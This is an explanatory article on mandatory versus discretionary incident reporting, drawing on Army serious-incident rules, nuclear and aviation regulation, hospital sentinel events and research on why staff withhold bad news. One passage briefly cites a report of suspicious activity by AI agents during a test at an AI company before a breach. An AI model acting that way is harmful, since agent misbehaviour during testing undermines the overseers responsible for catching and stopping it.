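# Mandatory versus discretionary reporting of serious incidents inside organisations

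## What it means for a report to be mandatory or discretionary

In incident reporting, people inside an organisation tell their superiors about events that caused harm or could have. Armed forces, hospitals, airlines, nuclear plants, banks and the companies that train the most capable AI models all depend on it. Under mandatory reporting, people must report certain kinds of event, whether or not they think the event is important. Under discretionary reporting, the person who notices an event decides whether it is important enough to report. Most real systems fall somewhere between the two.

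Suppose a technician, alone on the night shift at a chemical plant, sees the pressure in a tank climb above its usual range and then settle back. The gauge has misread before, and the reading is probably harmless. At one plant, a written rule requires the technician to phone the duty manager whenever the pressure passes a stated figure, though most of the time they find nothing wrong. At another plant, the technician must judge how likely a real fault is and how bad it could get, then decide whether to wake the manager or wait for the morning handover. A sensible person could reasonably do either. Both technicians may hold the same opinion of the reading, but only at the second plant does that opinion determine whether the manager hears about it.

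The first plant has a *standing duty*, a rule in force before anything happens that requires a person to report a listed kind of event. The second relies on *discretionary escalation*. The stated pressure is the *trigger*, the fact or judgement that brings a duty into force. The *reporting clock* is the time allowed between learning of an event and reporting it, which would be ten minutes if the technician had that long to make the call. The duty manager is a *relay*, who must decide whether to tell the plant's director and in what words.

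A *serious incident* is one that caused, or could easily have caused, grave harm or a loss of control, and that senior people need to know about. A *near miss* could have caused harm but did not. *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a chapter of Johnson's handbook on the subject, gives the example of a train that slid a coach and a half past the end of a station platform, with no damage or injuries. A near miss that came close to killing people is also a serious incident.

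Warships use standing duties on every watch. In 2017 the American destroyer USS Fitzgerald collided at night with a cargo ship, the ACX Crystal. Under the captain's orders for that night, which Defense News published, the officer in charge of the bridge had to report any vessel due to pass within 6,000 yards. The report was due when the vessel was 10,000 yards away or 20 minutes before its closest approach, whichever came earlier. The officer also had to call the captain "when in doubt". The duty to report was very clear, but the officer did not follow it. Before meeting the ACX Crystal, the Fitzgerald crossed ahead of three other ships inside the 6,000-yard limit, one of them at 650 yards, and the officer reported none of them, according to The Diplomat's *US Navy Reports on Collisions in Pacific* (2017). Seven sailors died in the collision. The US National Transportation Safety Board also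 pointed to the crew's fatigue, the captain's poor assessment of the route and weak oversight by the Navy, so calling the captain might not have prevented the collision.

### Five steps from event to action

Reporting involves several steps. Someone detects the event, recognises it as reportable, and reports it. Others relay the report, and then someone with authority acts on it. Gary Smith's *In-hospital cardiac arrest* proposed a closely similar "chain of prevention" for hospital patients whose condition is worsening, with links for staff education, monitoring, recognition, the call for help and the response. It has no separate link for relaying, a step that matters more where several layers of management stand between the witness and the person who can act.

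A standing duty most directly affects the reporting step. A technician who has seen the reading and knows the rule can no longer choose whether to report it. The same kind of rule can also bind the people who relay the report, if it is written to include them.

How much a mandatory rule helps workers recognise a reportable incident depends on its trigger. If the trigger is numerical, a worker who knows the figure only has to compare a reading with it. Recognition is almost as hard as it would be without the rule when the trigger is worded in terms of danger.

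A duty to report incidents does not include a duty to detect them. Britain's Civil Aviation Authority explains in *Guidance Material Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2021) that the obligation depends on awareness, meaning direct involvement in the event. A pilot who only hears of something over the radio may report it but has no legal duty to. On the Fitzgerald, according to Defense News, the bridge and the combat information centre (the room where sailors track radar contacts) exchanged no information about surrounding ships for three and a half hours before the collision. An officer who has not worked out how close a ship will pass cannot know that the 6,000-yard rule applies. The captain's orders addressed this with a separate instruction to plot the course of every vessel due to pass within 10,000 yards, and the reporting duty depended on that plotting.

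A reporting duty also doesn't govern what the recipient does with the report. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that on-call staff at OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity by AI agents on 27 June 2026 and judged that the test did not need to stop. An organisation that wants to guarantee a response needs a second rule requiring one. At American nuclear plants, for example, technical specifications require operators to shut the reactor down in certain conditions, and a separate regulation requires the plant to phone the regulator within four hours of starting the shutdown. More reporting may even do harm if nobody is required to follow up. In *To Err Is Human* (2000), its study of medical error in the United States, the Institute of Medicine warned that reports nobody analyses come to seem a waste of effort and weaken support for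 the whole system.

### Internal reports, reports to regulators and whistleblowing

The reports discussed so far go up the organisation's own chain, from technician to manager to director. A report to a regulator comes from the organisation itself, as a legal body, and goes to a public authority. A whistleblower is a member of the organisation who goes around the chain to an outside authority, a legislature or the press, often believing that the chain has failed or is itself the problem. People arguing about "mandatory reporting" often shift from one of these kinds of report to another.

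Reports to regulators depend on internal ones, because a company can report only what its staff and instruments have detected. In European aviation, Article 4 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014), which Britain has kept in amended form, requires pilots, maintenance staff, air traffic controllers and several other groups to report listed events within 72 hours of becoming aware of them, normally to the organisation they work for. The organisation then has 72 hours from when it becomes aware of the event to report it to the authority. The authority can therefore learn of an event as late as six days after the pilot did.

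In the American nuclear industry the legal duty to report falls on the licensee, the company that holds the plant's operating licence. The company has 60 days to file a written report after it "discovers" a reportable problem. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Event Report Guidelines 10 CFR 50.72 and 50.73* (2013), that period generally starts the day a technician sees the problem, even if an engineer or supervisor reviews it only later. The NRC makes some allowance for conditions that need an evaluation before anyone can tell whether they are reportable. Slow internal reporting therefore uses up part of the company's 60 days, and a technician who tells nobody could make the company late before any manager has heard of the problem. According to the NRC's *General Electric Advanced Technology Manual*, plants usually deal with this through an internal procedure that lists the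 reportable events and makes the shift manager responsible for reporting them.

Licensees must notify the NRC of information they have identified as having a significant implication for public health and safety. A licensee cannot avoid this duty by never declaring the information significant, because the steps it took to evaluate the information can show that it thought the matter important.

A law can therefore require a company to notify the state within a few days and still depend on individual discretion, if nobody inside the company has a duty to tell management. Whether the company reports an incident then depends on the judgement of whoever notices it first. Legislators can also make the internal record itself compulsory. The Institute of Medicine reported that, under American workplace-safety rules at the time, employers with eleven or more staff generally had to log injuries and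 illnesses and show the log to inspectors, but did not routinely send it anywhere.

The line between internal reporting and whistleblowing is not sharp, because some systems authorise staff to bypass a supervisor. The CAA treats the employer's system as the normal channel but lets staff who lack confidence in it report directly to the authority. Johnson describes how Swedish air traffic controllers normally report through their line supervisors but can also report in confidence to more senior staff, since the normal route might discourage reports about the supervisors themselves. People who use such channels are still following the organisation's rules. Disputes tend to begin when someone goes public. Johnson recounts how Mary Schiavo, inspector general of the US Department of Transportation, criticised the federal aviation regulator's inspections after the crash of a ValuJet airliner. Members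 of Congress attacked Schiavo for airing the concerns publicly before bringing them to Congress.

### Degrees of obligation

European aviation rules distinguish events that designated staff must report from events that people may report if they judge them relevant. However, some of the mandatory reports also depend on the reporter's judgement, which a standing duty is supposed to remove. The CAA explains that some listed events are plain facts, such as a collision between two aircraft, while others require the reporter to assess danger, such as a significant failure of airport equipment that endangered an aircraft or might have done. Someone who does not report such a failure because they judge that nobody was in danger has not broken the rule. The CAA acknowledges that it is harder to tell whether a person has complied in these cases.

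The arrangements described so far fall roughly into this order, from least discretion to most:

| Kind of arrangement | Example | What the person still has to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Factual trigger | A collision between aircraft; a ship due to pass within 6,000 yards | Whether the fact is present |
| Listed events, with a rule for doubtful cases | Nuclear shift staff who phone when unsure whether an event qualifies | Whether the event might be on the list |
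| Trigger based on danger | An equipment failure that might have endangered an aircraft | Whether anyone was at risk |
| Trigger based on significance | Information with a significant implication for public safety | How much the matter counts |
| Voluntary reporting | An aviation event outside the person's own list | Whether to report at all |

Requiring staff to report doubtful cases has a considerable effect for little effort, although some judgement remains. At American nuclear plants, shift staff who cannot tell whether an event meets the criteria will generally report it. If the report proves unnecessary, the plant can retract it with a second phone call, usually after engineers or managers have reviewed it. The CAA likewise expects anyone who suspects that an event is reportable, but cannot be certain, to report it.

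Reporting the same event can also be mandatory for one person and voluntary for another. If an airliner runs off the runway, the pilot in command must report it, while another crew member may choose whether to. The European Union's aviation safety agency (EASA) explains in *What is the reporting flow implied by the Regulation?* that the two categories exist to make people's obligations clear, and that authorities should handle both kinds of report in the same way.

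Some experts go further and hold that all reporting is fundamentally voluntary, since people can avoid even a mandated report. The Institute of Medicine mentions this view without adopting it. The view has some force as a description of what people can get away with, and the Fitzgerald's officer of the deck fits it well, but it leaves out how a mandate changes what it means to keep quiet. A technician who has discretion and keeps quiet has made a judgement call, perhaps a defensible one, whereas one who keeps quiet after the pressure passes the stated figure has broken a rule, and anyone with the tank's log can check. That difference shrinks as the trigger for reporting depends less on facts and more on judgement. Whether the difference leads to more reports in practice is an empirical question.

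### Response and learning

Organisations collect reports for two main reasons. The first is response, when someone with authority needs to act now. The second is learning, when analysts later study many events together to find patterns and early signs of worse accidents.

American nuclear regulation has separate rules for urgent response and for learning. When the regulator may have to act at once or answer public concern, the plant must phone within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event. For learning, the plant has 60 days to send a written report with root causes and corrective actions. The NRC notes that the telephone rule is generally in the present tense, because the event is probably still going on, and that the written-report rule is in the past tense. Some events require only one kind of report. If an ambulance takes a radioactively contaminated worker to hospital, the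 plant must phone but doesn't have to send a written report, while some minor faults appear only in written reports. When the regulator revised both rules, it based the deadlines on how soon it needed the information for prompt action (NRC, 2000) and dropped some reporting of events with little safety significance.

A report meant to prompt a response must quickly reach someone who can intervene. It can be rough, or even wrong, if the sender can correct it later. A report meant for learning can wait, but it needs detail. It should cover near misses as well as accidents, because near misses are far more common. Aviation's 72-hour deadline is reasonable for learning, but it would be useless for the technician watching the tank, who needs someone to intervene quickly.

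The Institute of Medicine distinguished instead between reporting for learning and reporting to hold hospitals accountable for harm. It recommended mandatory reporting of deaths and serious injuries, voluntary and confidential reporting of near misses, and separate systems for the two. Its recommendation was for American health care, and not all other industries have followed the same pattern. European aviation law, for example, makes reporting near collisions mandatory. Treating near misses purely as material for study is also risky, because the cause may still be there and the same problem may recur within hours. A voluntary system built for learning can allow for this. Johnson describes how staff at NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential scheme for American aviation, screen incoming reports for time-critical information, remove the names, and promptly pass the information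 to the regulator.

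## How a standing duty is written

Anyone who drafts a standing duty has to decide which events trigger it, who must report them, to whom, how fast and in what form. The US Army's written rules for its bases cover all of these points, including who gets a copy of the email. The duties on nuclear plants, airlines and hospitals differ on these points, and small differences in wording can change how much is left to the reporter's judgement.

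### Serious incident reports in the US Army

Army Regulation 190-45 requires commanders to send Army headquarters a "serious incident report" after certain events. According to the summary in *AR 190–45 Law Enforcement Reporting*, the system gives headquarters early notice and gives commanders information in time to answer questions from the Department of Defense and the press. It does not cover every crime, and the Army did not design it for comparing figures between commands.

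The regulation has three categories of incident, and U.S. Army Garrison West Point's *Garrison Commander's Critical Command Information Requirements (CCIR)* (2022) reproduces the lists for the two most serious. Category 1 includes riots, war crimes, terrorist attacks, threats to the President and the theft or loss of dangerous pathogens. These require an immediate phone call, and a report must reach the Army's watch centre within 12 hours. Category 2 is longer and consists mostly of crimes and accidents, such as kidnapping, thefts above $100,000 and nearly all deaths on a base. It requires only a written report, within 24 hours. Category 3 covers events that commanders below headquarters want to hear about, which each commander lists as "commander's critical information requirements".

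At West Point, the head of a garrison department, called a director, must phone the garrison commander or deputy when they identify an incident that "may require" a Category 1 or 2 report. The director then emails a brief account and a draft report as soon as feasible, and the operations staff notify the next headquarters within four hours. The director has to phone immediately for either category, so the distinction mainly affects the staff, who have to meet the 12-hour or 24-hour deadline. This division of labour seems sensible, because the director may know very little at first and the staff have time to look up the list.

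### The wake-up list at Fort Cavazos

In July 2023 the U.S. Army garrison at Fort Cavazos, Texas (now Fort Hood), issued its own five-page procedure, the *USAG Fort Cavazos Serious Incident Report (SIR) Reporting SOP*. It lists 13 "wake-up" events, which directors and office chiefs must report to the garrison commander immediately, by phone or in person, at any hour. They include a terrorist threat, a driver who gets through a gate and evades the guards, the death of a garrison employee, a bomb, a missing child and a significant loss of power or water. Within an hour the director must also send an email covering the "7Ws": who, what, when, where, why, what the unit is doing about it and what outside help it needs. Copies go to three operations officials and the base's operations centre.

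A separate list of 14 critical information requirements covers less urgent matters, including suicide attempts, unauthorised drones and any motorcycle accident involving garrison staff. During working hours, the director phones the commander about these too. At night, the director sends the email and waits until working hours to speak to the commander. With two lists, the commander can sleep through the less urgent events, and a director who calls at night about a wake-up event doesn't have to justify the call.

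The procedure adds two instructions for people who are unsure. "When in doubt report" applies when they don't know whether an event qualifies. If they are unsure of the facts, the garrison prefers an immediate first report to a fully accurate but late one. Without these instructions, a conscientious director could reasonably wait until they were sure.

The procedure is weaker on how the director finds out about an incident. It applies to everyone who works for the garrison, but only directors and office chiefs have to call the commander, and it sets no time limit for a guard or clerk to tell the director. West Point partly addresses this by requiring directors to set up reporting systems in their departments that can meet the policy's deadlines.

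### Nuclear plants, airlines and hospitals

eCFR's *Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors* requires the company that runs an American nuclear plant to report within one hour of declaring an emergency, or of departing from the plant's technical specifications under a provision that permits it. The company has four hours to report that the reactor's protection system activated while the reactor was running, and eight hours to report that the plant is in an unanalysed condition that significantly degrades safety. Activations that form part of a planned test don't have to be reported, and the failure of a single component usually doesn't either if a working backup could have done the same job.

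European aviation law puts the first duty to report on individuals, so a pilot who reports on time has met that duty even if the airline then misses its own deadline.

The Institute of Medicine described a programme for "sentinel events" that the Joint Commission, a private body that accredits American hospitals, began in 1996. It covered unexpected deaths and major permanent loss of function, and a short list of events that counted whatever the outcome: suicide under round-the-clock care, infant abduction, rape, a reaction to incompatible blood, and surgery on the wrong patient or body part. Hospitals could choose whether to report an event to the commission, but they had to analyse its causes. If the commission learned of an event from the press or an employee, the hospital still had to submit an acceptable analysis and could be put on an accreditation watch list if it did not.

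The Institute recommended mandatory reporting of a defined list of events in a standard format. It proposed that a new public-private forum, known as the National Quality Forum, maintain the reporting standards. In 2002 the Forum published a list of 27 "serious reportable events", and some states built mandatory systems on it.

| Duty | Who must report | Examples of triggers | First notice | Fuller account |
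| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Army, Category 1 | Commanders and directors | Riot, war crime, stolen pathogen | Immediate phone call | Report to the Army's watch centre within 12 hours |
| Fort Cavazos wake-up list | Directors and office chiefs | Gate breach, bomb, missing child | Immediate call or visit, at any hour | Email within one hour |
| US nuclear plants | The company | Declared emergency, reactor shutdown | Phone call within one, four or eight hours | Written report within 60 days, for many events |
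| European aviation | Pilots, maintenance staff, controllers and others | Collision, aircraft leaving the runway | To the employer within 72 hours | From employer to authority within another 72 hours |
| Joint Commission sentinel events, late 1990s | Hospitals | Wrong-patient surgery, infant abduction | Voluntary | Compulsory analysis of causes |

### Choosing the trigger

Lawyers distinguish rules, which settle in advance what people must do, from standards, which leave people to work out what is required. A speed limit of 30 miles per hour is a rule, while "drive at a safe speed" is a standard. The Department of Defense uses a standard when it describes a serious incident as one that, because of its sensitivity, nature or publicity, should come to the attention of Army headquarters. This is close to circular, since it amounts to telling people to report whatever headquarters ought to know.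 The Army's category lists replace most of this standard with particular events.

A list still leaves the drafter with choices about each event, such as which fires to include. The Army's Category 2 covers major fires that kill or seriously injure someone, cause more than $250,000 of damage or seriously degrade a unit's capabilities. West Point's garrison commander wants to hear of any fire that damages family housing or government property. At Fort Cavazos, a fire without casualties is a wake-up event only if it leaves property unusable for its purpose. The Army's dollar figure is hard to apply during a fire, even though it looks the most objective of these tests, because nobody standing outside a burning warehouse knows what the damage will cost. People there can see that the building is damaged, and they can probably tell before long whether anyone can use it.

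Numerical triggers work best when the reporter can count or measure on the spot. Category 2 has several, including 1,000 missing rounds of small-calibre ammunition, 100 grams of cocaine and ten people acting together to defy authority. The officer on USS Fitzgerald likewise had to call the captain at a set range. Numbers also create arbitrary cutoffs, so a seizure of 99 grams of cocaine isn't on the list, however worrying the circumstances.

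Another choice is how sure the reporter must be. Category 1 and 2 incidents are reportable whether "actual or alleged", and Fort Cavazos requires reports of hate crimes "suspected or confirmed". But the first item on the Fort Cavazos wake-up list is "valid threats" of terrorism, so someone must judge a threat valid before the duty clearly applies. An office chief could spend an hour deciding this and still be following the wording, although the instruction "When in doubt report" favours reporting before the question is settled.

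Hospital lists spare staff from having to judge whether an error caused a patient's death, which can take careful analysis. The Institute of Medicine noted that mandatory systems generally require reports of all serious adverse events (deaths and serious injuries resulting from medical care), because these are easy to identify and hard to conceal. Analysts work out later which of them involved error. Staff can still disagree about which deaths count. Under the Joint Commission's definition, for example, a death counted only if it was unrelated to the natural course of the patient's illness.

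Some triggers depend on how people or machines respond to an event, whatever the event was. Fort Cavazos directors must tell the commander whenever the emergency services send out their mobile command post. West Point's list includes a request for immediate help from outside the base. A nuclear plant has four hours to notify the regulator of a safety or environmental matter if it plans a news release or is notifying another government agency. The reporter doesn't have to judge how important the event is, because somebody has already treated it as important. Activation of a reactor's protection system is also reportable, whatever set it off.

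I think this is the most underrated device in these documents, because it covers events that nobody thought to list.

 

Such triggers have an obvious limit, which is that they do nothing when everyone ignores the event.

### The clock and the first notice

A reporting clock can start when an event happens or when someone discovers it. The main nuclear rule sets deadlines of one, four and eight hours from the "occurrence". A neighbouring rule on spent fuel, in eCFR's *Reporting requirements for specific events and conditions*, sets a deadline of four hours from discovery. At plants that process nuclear material, according to the text on FindLaw, the company has one hour to report after discovering that a person has taken in 30 milligrams or more of uranium. Discovery is the natural starting point there because nobody can see the uranium being absorbed. Even under the main rule, the clock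 can't always start at occurrence. The rule covers events up to three years old at the time of discovery, and if a plant finds a problem from last year, a four-hour deadline counted from occurrence has already passed.

Separating the first notice from the full report makes short deadlines practical. West Point tells directors to report without waiting for missing information and to supply it later. If nobody yet knows how a soldier died, the first report gives the manner of death as "undetermined" and a follow-up corrects it. At Fort Sill, an Army base in Oklahoma, the *Fires Center of Excellence Reporting Procedures* (2024) likewise provides for initial, updated and final reports. Few people could complete the form during an incident, because it has spaces for the weather, the use of seatbelts and alcohol, and the minute an ambulance left for hospital. For the most serious events, the commander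 therefore phones first, and the unit has two hours to send the initial written report.

A company that runs a nuclear plant must keep reporting while an event continues. After the first call, it must immediately tell the regulator about any worsening of conditions, how well its protective measures are working, and any plant behaviour "that is not understood". The regulator can also ask it to keep a line open. In the more serious classes of emergency, the company must switch on a data link within an hour, so that some information reaches the regulator without anyone deciding what to report.

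Most of these duties also send the report to more than one recipient, which makes it harder for any one person to stop it. At Fort Sill, the commander's phone call and the unit's written report are separate obligations. The form has a question on whether the brigade commander has notified the commanding general, so the operations centre can notice a missing call. The drawback is duplication, and Fort Sill's table numbers each event separately for each headquarters that may want the report. A threat against a senior Army leader is item 1.9 at the base, 13 at one higher command, 9 at another and 3 at a third. West Point asks its staff to keep dual reporting to a minimum.

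A report copied widely within a base may still never leave it. At West Point, the garrison commander or deputy approves each report before it goes up. Under the policy, Army Materiel Command, higher in the chain, also "reserves the right to decide what goes forward" to the Army's watch centre. A director can therefore be required to report an event while a headquarters several levels up has considerable discretion over whether to pass it on.

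### Catch-all clauses and the commander's opinion

Most of the Army lists include a catch-all clause. In Category 2, it covers any other incident that the commander "determines to be of concern" to headquarters, given its nature, gravity, possible consequences or potential for bad publicity. The Category 1 clause is almost identical but uses the phrase "immediate concern". For an event on neither list, the commander's view of whether the concern is immediate determines whether headquarters gets a phone call and a report within 12 hours or only a written report within 24 hours.

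Fort Cavazos's wake-up list and its list of lesser events have nearly the same catch-all clause for other events that would concern the commander. Suppose a director learns at two in the morning of an unusual event that neither list mentions. The director has to decide whether it would concern the commander, and then whether to phone now or send an email. Escalation is therefore discretionary for unfamiliar events, where the director has the least guidance.

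A catch-all is also hard to enforce, because a commander who never "determined" that an incident was of concern has not clearly broken the rule. Aviation's danger-based triggers have the same problem. Fort Sill's rule is stricter. Commanders there should report anything that *might* be of concern to the senior commander, under the instruction "If in doubt, report!" A commander who admits to having wondered about an incident without reporting it has clearly disobeyed that instruction. The wording still does not cover a commander who was wrongly confident that an incident was of no concern.

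These clauses also set an unusual test, because the reporter has to predict what a superior will care about. Bad publicity counts as well as the seriousness of the incident. This suits a system whose purposes include answering the press, but it is less suited to finding hazards, since a dangerous near miss with no witnesses may have little potential for publicity.

An older Army training text, *Serious Incident Report*, gave the commander's opinion a much larger role. It defined Category 1 as incidents that "in the opinion of the commander" were of immediate concern to the Department of the Army, and listed terrorist attacks, explosions and riots as examples. Read literally, this makes even an explosion reportable only if the commander thinks it important enough. In the later lists that West Point reproduces, an explosion that injures a soldier must be reported, and the commander's opinion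 mainly governs incidents they don't name. A subordinate or inspector could check compliance far more easily under these lists.

### What lists miss and what they bury

The best argument for leaving room for judgement is that drafters can list only what they have thought of. West Point's policy includes a list from the Army's installation command, dated July 2022. Nine of its 18 entries on base operations concern the pandemic or public-health emergencies, including closures due to COVID, shortages of protective equipment and staff without access to a vaccine. Entries that name COVID cannot have existed before 2020, so a garrison that had to close its school in the first weeks of the pandemic would have needed a more general clause, or someone's judgement, to know that it should tell headquarters. Writing a detailed list is also worth the effort mainly when the same kinds of event recur, and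 some of the worst incidents happen only once.

The nuclear rule's reference to plant behaviour that is not understood suggests a better answer to this problem than a catch-all. People can usually tell whether they understand what a machine is doing, often before they know whether it matters. As written, however, the clause applies only after some other event has already required a call. To catch something new, it would have to require a call by itself.

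Lists also tend to grow. Fort Sill's has 110 numbered entries (35 in Category 1, 53 in Category 2 and 22 in Category 3), and the changes noted at the front of the regulation account for 15 of them. At Fort Cavazos, the list of lesser events has a catch-all as its thirteenth item, followed by an item on dangerous dogs that looks like a later addition. Nobody is likely to remember 110 entries in the middle of an emergency. A duty officer without the list will probably guess from the seriousness of an incident whether it is included, which brings back the judgement that the list was supposed to replace. The recipient has a related problem, because a report of stolen explosives arrives through the same system as many lesser ones.

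Ranking events by urgency helps with this, and local commanders can adjust the ranking. Kidnapping is a Category 2 incident in the Army's regulation, but Fort Sill treats it as Category 1. Keeping the list short also helps. The Institute of Medicine argued for a narrow definition of reportable events in hospitals, partly because reporting systems are expensive to run.

When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) revised its notification rule in the 1980s, it intended to require early reports only on matters of value to its own work, according to its *Immediate Notification Requirements of Significant Events At Operating Nuclear Power Reactors*. In 2018 the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the nuclear industry, petitioned the NRC to remove every immediate notification requirement for events short of an emergency. The petition, as the NRC (2018) summarised it, argued that duplicate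 notifications "serve no safety function". Plants already had procedures for telling the resident inspectors, the NRC's own staff at each site, who could inform their managers.

The NRC's staff thought some unnecessary reports could be cut but warned that dropping some notifications could leave the agency less aware of significant events and make those events less visible to the public. In 2021 the commissioners ordered work on a new rule, with conditions. The staff could not make resident inspectors take over the companies' job of gathering, checking and passing on information, and had to stop if the changes would unacceptably weaken the agency's awareness of events, according to an NRC presentation. The staff then recommended removing six of the notifications, clarifying the guidance on two and leaving the others unchanged, according to the NRC's notice.

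The industry reasonably argues that a second report of the same event may ordinarily add nothing. But an informal conversation with an inspector has no fixed trigger or deadline, and it relies on the inspector to pass the news on. The commissioners' conditions kept the responsibility for reporting with the company. The NRC's separate rule for new reactors, in the eCFR, keeps the one-, four- and eight-hour deadlines but lets companies use other means of communication for the four- and eight-hour reports.

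In September 2026 the NRC proposed updating the non-emergency notifications for existing plants as part of a wider overhaul of reactor regulation (gHale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026). The final rule is expected on 31 March 2027, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026).

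## Why people hold back reports

A written duty to report has no effect unless the person who notices an incident follows it, and that person may have reasons not to. Some are emotional, such as dread of giving the boss bad news. But even an employee who feels no dread can be better off keeping quiet, because reporting and silence have different consequences for the employee than for the organisation.

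### A model of the decision

Suppose an employee notices something odd and thinks it is serious with probability *p*. If they report it and it turns out to be harmless, the false alarm costs them *F*, in embarrassment, lost time or an irritated manager. If they keep quiet and it turns out to be serious, their silence costs them *M*. The expected cost of reporting is then (1 − *p*) × *F*, and the expected cost of silence is *p* × *M*. Reporting is the cheaper choice when

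*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a false alarm does the organisation 1 unit of harm and a missed incident does it 99. The organisation then wants to hear about anything with more than a 1% chance of being serious. A false alarm does the employee 5 units of harm, because they look foolish, and a missed incident does them only 20, because most of the damage falls on other people. The employee therefore reports only what they think has more than a 5/(5 + 20), or 20%, chance of being serious. The organisation never hears about anything the employee puts between 1% and 20%.

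In a hypothetical case, an employee notices 100 unusual events, each with a 10% chance of being serious. They lose 4.5 on average by reporting an event and 2 by staying silent, so they report none. About ten of the events turn out to be serious, and the organisation loses 990 in total. If the employee had reported all 100, the organisation would have lost about 90 from false alarms.

Suppose the organisation punishes silence, with an expected penalty of 25 (the punishment multiplied by the chance of getting caught). If the penalty applies only when the event proves serious, it raises *M* from 20 to 45, and the employee's threshold falls to 5/50, or 10%. That is an improvement, but the employee still keeps quiet about anything between 1% and 10%. If the penalty applies whenever a listed, observable event goes unreported, the employee can expect to lose at least 25 by staying silent, even when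 the event is harmless, and at most 5 by reporting it, so the employee is always better off reporting.

| Who decides, and under what penalty | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of silence | Reports when *p* is above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The organisation | 1 | 99 if serious | 1% |
| Employee, no penalty | 5 | 20 if serious | 20% |
| Employee, penalty only if the event proves serious | 5 | 45 if serious | 10% |
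| Employee, penalty for any unreported listed event | 5 | 45 if serious, 25 if harmless | Always reports |

A penalty for failing to report a listed event can also be far smaller than one that depends on the outcome. To bring the employee's threshold down to the organisation's 1%, the outcome-based penalty would need an expected value of 475, while the penalty for not reporting would need only 4.75. This is because, at a 1% chance of harm, the outcome-based penalty applies to one in a hundred unreported events and the other applies to all of them. Penalising every failure to report a listed event is the main thing a standing duty can do that discretion cannot, since under discretion a reasonable judgement that turns out wrong breaks no rule.

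The penalty only works if someone compares the events with the reports. Otherwise the chance of getting caught is close to zero, and so is the expected penalty. An organisation can also leave penalties alone and reduce how much employees lose when they raise a false alarm. In this example, the employee's threshold would fall to 1% if they lost about 0.2 instead of 5 from a false alarm.

The model assumes that a correct report does the reporter no harm, which is often untrue, especially when the report reveals their own mistake. If that harm is 10, the employee's threshold for reporting without a penalty rises from 20% to 33%. If it is 20, the same as the harm from staying silent, they gain nothing by reporting even when they are certain. Legal immunity for reporters works mainly by reducing this harm.

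Few people do this arithmetic. The research on silence is useful mainly for showing what goes into *F* and *M*, and how people arrive at *p*.

### Giving bad news

People hesitate to pass on bad news even when it isn't their fault and nobody is going to punish them for it. The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* describes an experiment that Rosen and Tesser published in 1970. Volunteers who thought they were there to compare deodorants overheard that a man called Glenn Lester should phone home immediately because there was either very good or very bad news for him. When Lester came in, nine of the volunteers with good news gave him the full message at once, but only two of those with bad news did. Those with bad news took longer and were more likely to tell him to phone home without saying whether the news was good or bad. Both groups said they felt equally responsible for passing the message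 on.

A person inside an organisation can hold back a report by sending the manager an email that only asks for a call back at some point. The sender has made contact, but the manager does not know the matter is urgent. Requirements such as the "7Ws" at Fort Cavazos make this harder to do, because the email has to contain the news itself.

Psychologists disagree about why people are reluctant to pass on bad news. Bond and Anderson had volunteers give people their test results. Volunteers who thought the recipient could see them were much slower to deliver bad results than good ones, while those who thought they were out of sight delivered both at the same speed. This suggests that people hold back because they are concerned about how they will look.

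*It's More Than Self-Presentation* (Dibble, 2017) found that fear of upsetting a friend predicted reluctance to share the friend's exam result much more strongly than fear of blame did. Dibble asked 360 students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's result and that the friend then asked about it. The analysis used the 309 who correctly remembered whether the friend had asked in person, by text or by email. On a seven-point scale, reluctance averaged 5.4 when the friend had failed and 2.3 when the friend had passed. The channel the friend used made no difference.

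Bond and Anderson timed what people did, whereas Dibble asked students how they would feel in an imaginary conversation with a close friend. Someone who wakes a superior at night is probably more worried about looking foolish than about hurting the superior's feelings, although neither study tested that situation. Dibble also asked how obliged the students felt to share the result, which accounted for about 4% of the variation in their reluctance, compared with 53% for whether the news was good or bad. A vague sense of obligation evidently does little to overcome reluctance, which is some reason to put the obligation in writing and attach consequences to it.

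O'Neal, Levine and Frank (1979), in *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, "lost" postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt and counted the cards that strangers returned. In every city except Madrid, people returned fewer cards when the message was bad for the recipient, but only when the message was important. This is a serious problem for incident reporting, since important bad news is what senior people most need to hear.

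### Leaving it to someone else

The more people who notice a problem, the less likely any one of them may be to report it. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Darley and Latané put students in separate rooms to talk over an intercom. Another participant, whose voice was a recording, then seemed to have a seizure. When students believed that nobody else was listening, 85% went for help before the seizure ended. The figure fell to 62% when they believed there was one other listener, and to 31% when they believed there were four. Those who did nothing were often visibly distressed, so indifference doesn't explain their inaction. Darley and Latané called the effect diffusion of responsibility.

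In the model's terms, other witnesses reduce *M*, because each person expects to bear only part of the blame and hopes that someone else has already called. A duty that names the person who must report removes this excuse for them. Clear roles also seem to help in ordinary office work. According to The Decision Lab, Fulk and Mani surveyed more than 300 employees of a large public utility in the 1980s and found that people who were unsure what their role required distorted information more.

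Making one person responsible for reporting lets everyone else assume that the matter is being handled. If that person misreads the situation, nobody else has a duty to correct them.

### Silence at work

Employees usually have longer to decide whether to speak up than participants in a staged laboratory emergency, and they often have to keep working with the people involved. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin interviewed 40 employees from consulting, finance and other industries for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an important issue with a boss. Their most common reason was fear that others would see them as negative or as troublemakers. Many also feared damaging a relationship, and about a quarter thought that speaking up would be pointless. The competence of a colleague or supervisor was among the subjects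 they most often kept to themselves.

The sample was small, and the interviewers asked about workplace problems in general, not dangerous incidents. But the answers suggest that *F* consists largely of damage to reputation, which formal protection against dismissal does little to prevent. Futility instead affects the perceived benefit of reporting, because someone who expects the boss to ignore a report sees no point in making it, however serious they believe the event to be.

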